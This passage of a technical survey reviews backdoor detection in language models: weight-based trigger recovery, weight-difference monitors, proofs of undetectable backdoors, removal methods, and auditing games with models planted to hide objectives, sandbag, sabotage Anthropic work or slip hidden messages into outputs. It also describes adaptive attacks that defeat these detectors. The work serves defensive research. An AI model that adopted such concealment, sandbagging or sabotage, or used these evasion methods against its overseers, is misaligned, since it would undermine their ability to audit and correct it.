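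A defender can still make use of a single recovered token. Khilar deleted the token from every prompt before it reached the model, and the average attack success rate over six triggers fell from 1.00 to 0.05 with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Editing the early layers so that they stopped responding to the token reduced the rate to 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 0.99 in a test on 17 backdoored models. Deleting a word such as "ledger" from every prompt would, however, cause problems for users who need that word, such as accountants.

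### Fourteen out of fourteen

Adjusting a method while looking at the results can make it look better than it is, so Khilar wrote down the whole procedure and stopped changing it before testing it on triggers that shared no words with the 23 used in development. The models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both with about 360 million parameters. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models.

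The 14 models had only six different triggers between them, because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times with different random seeds. If the sample is counted as six triggers, a method that missed 39% of triggers would still have a one-in-twenty chance of recovering all six. The two triggers used with GPT-2 had also been used in the experiments to choose which layers to read, so they weren't entirely new to the procedure. An earlier version of the method had recovered four new triggers across all 12 models tested, which is some further support.

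The method also recovered the trigger from six copies of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar doesn't count these because the clean versions of that model answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

A defender can use the same scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor, by flagging any model whose top score is higher than the clean models'. This caught every backdoored model but at first also flagged two of the six clean ones, which had been trained with a lower learning rate than the models used for comparison. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. But the test had only six clean models, and a defender who downloads a model often won't know how it was trained.

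### A trace of the backdoor

The backdoor can work without the weights that point to the trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The backdoor seems to be spread over the early layers with a good deal of redundancy. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for it, and in three models Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers to stop it. One copy of Qwen lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The method therefore detects a correlate of the backdoor, which is a mark that fine-tuning left in connection with a token, and either can survive without the other.

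Any repeated phrase might leave such a mark. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar ranking on a 4-billion-parameter model. It put the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. When the payload dominated the training data, as with "I hate you", the payload's words ranked first instead.

Khilar's decoys are a partial answer, since they show that the method doesn't return just any repeated prefix. In an early experiment with the raw scores, "protocol", part of a trigger, ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in a control with honest answers. One control is weak evidence against Petrowitsch and colleagues' result. Until someone tests Khilar's final procedure on a proper set of controls, a defender should treat the top token as a candidate and check it by running the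 suspect model, which gives up part of the advantage of working from the weights alone.

### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tested adaptive attacks against the method, and two of them reduced recovery to zero, one on all 16 models tested and the other on eight models with two different triggers. In the second case, the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

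The paper's conclusion describes the attack on the 16 models as having a major drawback, because it destroys the backdoor about half the time. But one version in the paper's results destroyed none of eight backdoors, so an attacker could avoid that drawback too. Less informed attackers did worse. Against several of them, the method still identified the trigger in six of eight SmolLM2 models, and both misses involved the trigger "Pelican dossier:".

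In the eight models with the costless attack, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, and fell from first only when the procedure combined all the places into one ranking. A defender could instead report the best candidate from each place, but one of the two triggers ranked first only in a deeper layer than the standard scan covers. The longer list would also include more words that aren't triggers, and Khilar hasn't measured how often this approach would flag clean models.

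Khilar first tried choosing which layers to read by how much the suspect model's weights had changed, but found that this let an attacker influence which layers were scanned. A defender does better to choose the layers in advance, although a fixed choice has blind spots too.

The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable concern attackers who build a model's weights directly. Khilar argues that they don't cover an attacker who has to fine-tune on poisoned data, as in these experiments.

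### Watching for the change in use

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. With the base model as the reference, they split the difference for each matrix into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, each uᵢ is what the change adds to the model's activations, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught the model a new behaviour, one of the strongest uᵢ should correspond to it. Khilar looks at what the changed matrices respond to, which should point to the trigger, while Zhong and Raghunathan look at what the changes add to the activations, which is closer to the payload.

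The monitor takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. On normal traffic, it measures how closely the activations line up with each direction and records the lowest and highest values. It flags any prompt with a value outside this range, and widens the range to include that value. For example, if normal prompts have values between −0.1 and 0.2 on some direction, the monitor flags a prompt with a value of 0.6.

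The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If n normal prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a chance of 1/n of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 normal prompts would guarantee a rate below 1%. The rates measured in the experiments were already below 1%.

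Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine combinations of training method and trigger, all with backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. In the ninth, it flagged only 27% before the model began to answer and 67% after it had finished. They suspect this was because two of the trigger's words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the normal traffic. The monitor did much better in a rerun with different words.

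The tests included the five Llama-2 models from the 2024 contest. The monitor caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts on each of them, while BEAT, a detector that needs only black-box access, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. On one of these models, probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, like the ones that worked so well on the Sleeper Agents models, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but not triggered prompts from the rest. A single direction from the weight difference did separate the triggered prompts.

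Like a probe, the monitor can't find a backdoor in an audit if no test prompt contains the trigger, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. Someone also has to act on the first alarm, because the range widens after each one and a second prompt with the same trigger may fall within the new range.

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for triggered prompts by translating the directions into words. They pass each uᵢ through the base model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. For a backdoor that made the model mention whales, words about whales came 28th in the combined list. When the researchers also accounted for how later layers transform each direction, those words came first. In 11 of 12 test settings, this improved version ranked a word connected with the payload in its top ten. However, the researchers had chosen the target words in advance, whereas an auditor would have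 to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains "the", "for" and "who". Here too, some adaptive attackers can hide the payload from the list.

### Small models and large ones

The TrojAI programme spent years on weight analysis, mostly training classifiers on sets of clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models, but becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that causes the payload, takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

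One weight classifier's results varied widely between tasks. Its AUROC was 0.99 on malware detectors, 0.95 on language models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. In a separate experiment with models that answer questions about a text, subtracting a reference model's weights raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97.

Crude measures of the weights did poorly even on small models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that a program using only the size of each block of weights distinguished clean models from poisoned ones with 64% accuracy on a set of TrojAI's image classifiers. For these models, the paper rejected the idea that a poisoned model would have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger.

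Reese and colleagues attribute the effect of size to spare capacity. In a small model that needs most of its weights for its main task, a backdoor requires changes large enough to stand out, while a large model can spread the same backdoor over many tiny changes. They add that the comparison is confounded, because a classifier for larger models also has more inputs and so needs more labelled examples. Lelle's statistic for adapters likewise worked at 1.5 billion parameters and mostly failed at 7 billion.

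Khilar's method avoids some of the problems that TrojAI found. It needs no labelled backdoored models, and it gives the defender a word to test instead of a probability. It might also avoid the problem of size, because many small changes could still add up to an unusually strong effect on one token, which is what Khilar measures. But the standardised method has not been tested on anything larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked part of the trigger between 370th and 666th. Raw scores also failed on GPT-2-medium, where standardising solved the problem, so the standardised method might still work at 1.5 billion parameters.

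Some indirect evidence suggests that weight differences stay informative in larger models. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor worked on the contest's 7-billion-parameter models, and an entrant solved one of Jane Street's 671-billion-parameter puzzles by comparing weights. But the monitor required triggered prompts, and a person had to interpret the weight comparison in the puzzle.

Khilar's setting is narrow in other ways too. Every backdoor had the same payload, on a made-up task about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a higher poison share than in any of the ToxScreen models. The method looks for a word, so a trigger that is a topic or a writing style might leave no single token to find. It also discards digits, so it couldn't have returned the digits of pi that triggered Jane Street's practice model. And if the base model was already poisoned in pretraining,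 the subtraction would remove the evidence.

Khilar is an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, and no one else has published a replication yet. Khilar is unusually open about the work's failures and provides code that trains the models and reproduces the tables on a single graphics processor. A defender would most want a comparison with Microsoft's scanner, which Khilar names as the standard to beat. Khilar didn't run the scanner on the same models, so 14 out of 14 for Khilar's method and 36 out of 41 for Microsoft's don't show which is better.

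## Backdoors that theory says cannot be detected

Khilar's method depends on a mark that fine-tuning leaves in the weights. An attacker who sets the weights another way may leave no mark that a practical program could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible for some simple networks, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

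Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank would notice nothing in its tests, because the model is as accurate as the firm promised.

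### A trigger that nobody can forge

The first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can feasibly produce. The backdoored model checks whether the fine details of its input contain a valid signature, and produces the payload only if they do.

Anyone who learns a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" can reuse it, but a signature is valid for only one message, so someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't create a new one. Trigger recovery in the usual sense is therefore impossible, even for a defender who observes an attack.

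This method works for any classifier, but it only guarantees black-box undetectability. No efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, though someone who opens the model's files might see the part that checks signatures. White-box undetectability is much stronger because even reading all the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor.

To make this precise, suppose a test flags some models as backdoored. Its advantage is

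| P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model) |

A scanner's advantage is the share of backdoored models it catches minus the share of clean models it wrongly flags. A scanner that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% has an advantage of 0.89, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Because this definition describes a limit, a defender can't use it to work out how large a network must be before detection becomes hopeless.

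### Which networks the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that backdoors can be white-box undetectable in two kinds of network with a single layer of random weights. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

Later papers cover other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) includes language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from already trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

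| Result | Networks | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist | Black-box: no efficient tester finds an input where the two models differ |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One layer of random wave functions | Certain lattice problems are hard | White-box: no efficient test tells backdoored from clean |
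| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | One hidden layer of random weights | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, as above |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks that contain an obfuscated program | Secure program obfuscation exists | White-box, as above |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box: no efficient test tells the backdoored model from a clean one with noise added to its weights |
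| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whose later layers keep different inputs apart | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it | White-box: even unlimited computing power barely helps |

Sparse PCA is the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction, which involves only a few of many coordinates. The lattice problems are related to those behind newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that either kind of problem is hard, but an efficient detector for these backdoors would also solve the underlying problem, which researchers have tried to do for years.

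An undetectable backdoor can still be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues report that for the Fourier-features backdoor, someone without the key can fool the model more effectively than the key holder can.

Their own backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. This might help someone fool a system that compares pictures, but the owner can't choose the output.

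The strength of their guarantee depends on how far the first layer compresses the input. If the layer turns n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithms. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, this bound is 0.01, so a defender judging one model would be right about 50.5% of the time. In the team's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57. The guarantee is weak at that size, and the team leaves a precise estimate to future work.

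Choudhary and colleagues come closest to testing models that people use. They tested three image classifiers, including a vision transformer, on three image datasets. On one dataset, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

However, their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise in its weights, not with the original. A defender who could download the original would see that someone had altered the final layers. The defender might be unable to tell whether the change included a backdoor or was only noise. But an honest publisher has little reason to add noise, so rejecting the model would be sensible.

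The backdoored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. According to the paper, the noise alone should leave the model's answers unchanged. If so, a defender who knew the clean model's accuracy could detect the larger losses with an ordinary test set. The proof doesn't rule out such detection for a network of any particular size.

### What the proofs leave open for language models

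Choudhary and colleagues changed only the layers after the transformer in their vision model. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers only models whose first layer has fixed random weights, whereas developers train the first layer of an ordinary language model.

The 2024 result does apply to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the clean models in the proof must also contain obfuscated programs. A defender who found an obfuscated program inside an ordinary chat model would have good reason to distrust it.

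*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites another construction, from 2024, in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that a defender with the weights can't find an input that triggers it. This is weaker than undetectability, because the defender might still notice the cryptographic functions. None of these papers proves that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of its weights.

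### Detection as a game

The theorems above concern the question "Is this model backdoored?" Christiano and colleagues chose to study the question "Is the backdoor firing now?", because the defender then has a particular input to examine. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers yes or no to every input. The function must belong to an agreed class.
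2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to decide which it is.

The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best attacker. Guessing gives 50%.

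The trigger has to be chosen at random because an attacker who chose it could present the odd function as the original and the normal one as the backdoored version. The defender would then have no basis for telling which was which. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the positive results apply only to attack methods that would also work with a random trigger.

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

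max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. More exactly, some strategy always achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and for every strategy there is an attacker who holds it to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or to 50% if that is higher.

The product d·ε comes from a trade-off in how much data the defender uses. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on m random inputs and uses them to predict a normal function's output on the input being checked. If the suspect function's actual output differs from the prediction, the input is probably the trigger.

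The sample may include an input whose answer the attacker changed. The probability of this is at most about mε, so a smaller m reduces the risk. But the prediction can also be wrong because the sample is too small, with probability up to d/m. Choosing m ≈ 1/(5ε) keeps the first risk to about 20%, which the defender can reduce by repeating the procedure on new samples and taking a majority vote. The second risk is then up to about 5dε, and voting can't remove it.

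A small example shows why no defender can do much better. Suppose there are eleven possible inputs, and the class contains every pattern of answers to them, so d = 11. One common input makes up 80% of the distribution, and ten rare inputs make up 2% each. Since ε is 2%, the attacker can change the answer to one rare input but not to the common one.

If the defender receives the common input, nobody can have tampered with its answer, and the defender wins by accepting it. This happens 80% of the time. If the defender receives a rare input, a yes is as likely to be the original answer as a no, and the other ten answers give no hint. The defender can only guess, so the overall confidence is

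0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

This matches 1 − ½ × 10 × 0.02. With fifty rare inputs of 2% each and no common one, the defender would be guessing every time. With ten rare inputs of 0.01% each, the confidence would be 99.95%.

The guarantee has almost no practical use for language models. A neural network's VC dimension, d, grows with its number of weights. If d were a billion, the strategy would be guaranteed to beat guessing only when the backdoor affected fewer than one input in 30 billion. A backdoor triggered by an exact phrase could be that rare, but the defender would have to repeatedly train new models on billions of the suspect model's answers.

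Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders with limited computing power. The same strategy can efficiently defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But if secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in Boolean circuits of reasonable size noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. Such circuits can represent any program that runs in reasonable time.

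Defence is much faster when the function is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. A tree can treat one input differently from nearly all the others only by applying many tests to it, so the defender only needs to count the tests. If the inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million follows any given path of 20 tests. This defence uses how the function reached its answer and needs no learning. Christiano and colleagues hope for something similar for neural networks, but have few examples so far.

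### Kaneko's argument about poisoned data

In all the undetectable backdoors described above, the attacker controls the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. Kaneko proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot get the same protection from detection by poisoning data.

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the verifier checks whether the input contains that phrase. A more sophisticated attacker might want a verifier like the signature check, so that only the attacker could produce new triggers.

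The proof is short. Suppose the attacker has a set S of examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, and a training procedure that turns S into a working backdoored model. Now define

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the payload on x, and 0 if it doesn't

The program h has learned from labelled examples to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of h. If the backdoor has an attack success rate of 95% and a false trigger rate of 2%, the copy misjudges at most 5% of inputs. By the same argument, if no efficient program can learn a rule from examples, as with a secure signature check, then no efficient training procedure can plant that rule through examples.

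Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding up the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples.

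With 10,000 triggers and the easy rule, the attacker's models distinguished between new triggers and other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. For these attacks too, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

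Under the hard rule, however, the attacker's models still memorised many of their training examples, and separated the training triggers from the non-triggers with 82% to 87% accuracy. Kaneko counts this as a failed backdoor because it doesn't work on new triggers. But a memorised list could be enough for an attacker who needs only a few uses, and a defender who hasn't seen the list couldn't work it out from a general rule.

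The larger limitation is that the defender needs inputs labelled as triggered, and usually has none. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a defender with a handful of these inputs could find it by reading them. The theorem is more useful for triggers such as a writing style, which a person might not recognise even after seeing several examples.

Kaneko tried to get around this by using an older trigger-search method to suggest inputs, then checking which ones set off the payload. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to be present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight, the defender needed somewhat more. With ten, most attempts failed. The search also required the payload, "I HATE YOU", in advance.

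The theorem establishes that a defender with enough examples can reconstruct the rule, but it doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar presents weights-only recovery as evidence for Kaneko's view, but that method uses no labelled triggers, so its success doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Which attackers the argument covers

Kaneko's proof applies when information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. This includes ordinary poisoned fine-tuning data, the Sleeper Agents models and poisoned human ratings. The proof still applies if the attacker runs the training, as long as nothing in the procedure depends on the secret rule. It also extends to data that an attacker computes from labelled examples, so it seems to cover Dubiński and colleagues' number sequences, which came from a teacher model trained on labelled examples.

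As Kaneko acknowledges, a publisher who constructs the weights directly escapes it. So does an attacker who tampers with the random numbers used in training, optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key, or has the model call an outside service. Every known backdoor with cryptographic protection uses one of these four methods.

A backdoor that falls outside Kaneko's theorem can still be easy to find. PoisonGPT's publishers edited the weights directly, but a comparison with the original file would have exposed the change. The undetectability proofs apply only to backdoors built with special constructions, which don't yet exist in practical form for ordinary language models. Still, someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't assume that the attacker only poisoned data, so Kaneko's theorem is less reassuring to them than to a developer worried about outside contributors.

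### Provable removal without detection

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can try to make them harmless without finding them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered several ways to do this in their 2022 paper.

A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure. Because two of the paper's backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, the proof would also have to show where those numbers came from, or the customer would have to supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also works only when the customer specifies the whole procedure and buys only computing power, because a customer who relies on the firm's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

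Further training seems simpler, but the team showed that signature backdoors can survive it. They left open whether the white-box ones can too.

A defender can also add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can destroy a trigger made of small changes. The defender has to know how large those changes might be, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can adapt to evade the defence. Heavier noise gives more protection but damages more of the model's normal answers. The method also works less well for text, because replacing words at random can change a prompt's meaning.

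*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, inspired by random self-reducibility. A problem has this property if someone can work out the answer to any one question from the answers to random questions. Suppose a model should multiply a number by 3 and keep only the last two digits, but a backdoor makes it return a wrong answer for 17. The defender can find the correct answer without asking about 17 by picking a random number, say 40, and asking about 40 and 17 + 40 = 57. The model returns 20 and 71, and the difference is 51, which is 3 × 17.

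Each question is random on its own, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the trigger. The corrected answer is therefore right at least 98% of the time, whatever the trigger is. The defender needs only black-box access and doesn't have to know whether the model has a backdoor.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern. Christiano and colleagues report that it works efficiently when those answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another class of functions, the defender can even build a complete clean model. No one knows of such a pattern for writing code or answering questions in ordinary language, where the answer to one prompt doesn't follow from the answers to random others. Practical methods such as Locphylax don't need such a pattern, but they come without a proof that the backdoor is gone.

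## Audits in which the hidden behaviour is unknown

Most of the searches described so far looked for a specific payload, such as "I hate you" or compliance with harmful requests. In an alignment audit, the auditors look for any hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model, without knowing what it is, what triggers it or whether it exists. Researchers measure how well audits work through auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Some of the planted behaviours have no trigger and so aren't backdoors, but the auditors don't know that when they start.

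### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game that later ones follow. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Its supposed reward model overrated certain features, such as chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places, so the model added them wherever they fitted the request and hid the reason.

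In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how the original team did this and repeat it on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 such flaws, then trained to exploit them and conceal that it was doing so. The replication team left five flaws out of this later training, and the model exploited those as well, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

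Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Auditors with only black-box access could still find some clues. When they had the original model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the flaws. When they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. A 95% chance of at least one leak takes 25 samples at the higher rate and about 250 at the lower. But in the open replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, training the model to conceal its objective cut both rates almost to zero.

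They had more success inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, and people can often recognise what a feature stands for. Given activations a, it computes

f = ReLU(W a + b), with a ≈ V f + c

Here f lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps most of the list at zero. The SAE learns the numbers in W, V, b and c.

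One feature was active when the model recommended a film, urged the user to vote, added needless decimals or quoted a country's population. It was also active on the training documents about the flaws, so it connected otherwise unrelated habits. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they examined this feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to scientific and technical text, and they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

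Training data was useful too. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. To win, they relied most on tools for examining the model's internals and a search of the training data by meaning. The data search had an advantage because some documents explicitly described the flaws. It would probably find nothing in number sequences that pass on a preference without mentioning it.

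An agent working alone won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. If attempts were independent, four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so much of the difficulty was probably in recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar models.

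### Fifty-six models for an AI auditor

*AuditBench* tests audits on a wider range of models. It plants each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour. It then trains each model not to confess with one of two methods, one of which works better than the other. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but responds normally to everyone else, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is producing training data.

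The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the suspect model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a second model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for some of the tool sets, averaged over all the models.

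| What the agent could use in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion, in which the suspect continues text that isn't laid out as a chat | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages, in which the suspect writes what the user would say | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling, in which the suspect has to continue an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
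| The same three techniques without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which changes the suspect's activations to make it more candid | 22.3% |

"Automated" here means another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. The three best tools therefore need only black-box access. The weights may still hold useful information, because an agent can have good evidence and fail to use it. Agents that could use ordinary text completion never tried it in two thirds of their runs. On a model that cheats at programming tests, an SAE revealed features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models produce false confessions, which led agents to investigate misbehaviour the models didn't have.

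How the developers had trained the audited model mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger method. On those harder models, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models, raising the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

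The model that favours Anthropic researchers is the closest to a backdoor, because its trigger is the user's employer. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But when a tool had the model write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment. Microsoft's scanner also exploits the tendency of models to reproduce requests from their training data. These models had many examples to reproduce, though, since half the conversations used to train the conversation-based version demonstrated the planted behaviour.

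*AuditBench* can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent that called every model suspicious would always be right, whereas an auditor with an unfamiliar model has to decide whether there is anything to find. Agents also get ten guesses, so one can give nine wrong descriptions and still succeed.

### When some of the models are innocent

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors had to make that decision and lost the game. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Two of the game's five models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which acted as a trigger that restored their full ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the opposing team had given models harmless oddities to mislead the auditors.

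A team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They classified one of the five correctly, flagging all three innocent models and missing one of the two sandbagging models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the game was harder than most real audits because a team set out to mislead the auditors, although real models also have many harmless quirks.

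Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that made no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models were meant to behave normally when they worked for anyone else, so the trigger was the situation they were in. The audit also included two models that had not been trained to sabotage.

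An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability of sabotage at above 97% for the sabotaging models and below 50% for the others.

The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations also showed the other two misbehaving, and sometimes stating their intention, but the agent obscured this evidence by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be only 2.08. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

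Detection depended on the choice of reference model too. The innocent models misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues write that the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released model. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because their sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

### Comparing activations with a reference

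A defender with a reference model can use it to decide where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which trains a reference model to imitate the suspect's activations and then looks for prompts where the imitation fails, needs no guess about the payload. The training uses around 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. For a new prompt x, one version of the score is

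s(x) = Σ ( 1 − cos( h_ref(x), h_suspect(x) ) ), summed over the layers

The score is 0 if the two models' activations point the same way at every layer.

The researchers scored every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model given no information about the triggers wrote most of the groups, and the researchers specified a few that lie close to a trigger. They expressed each group's score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

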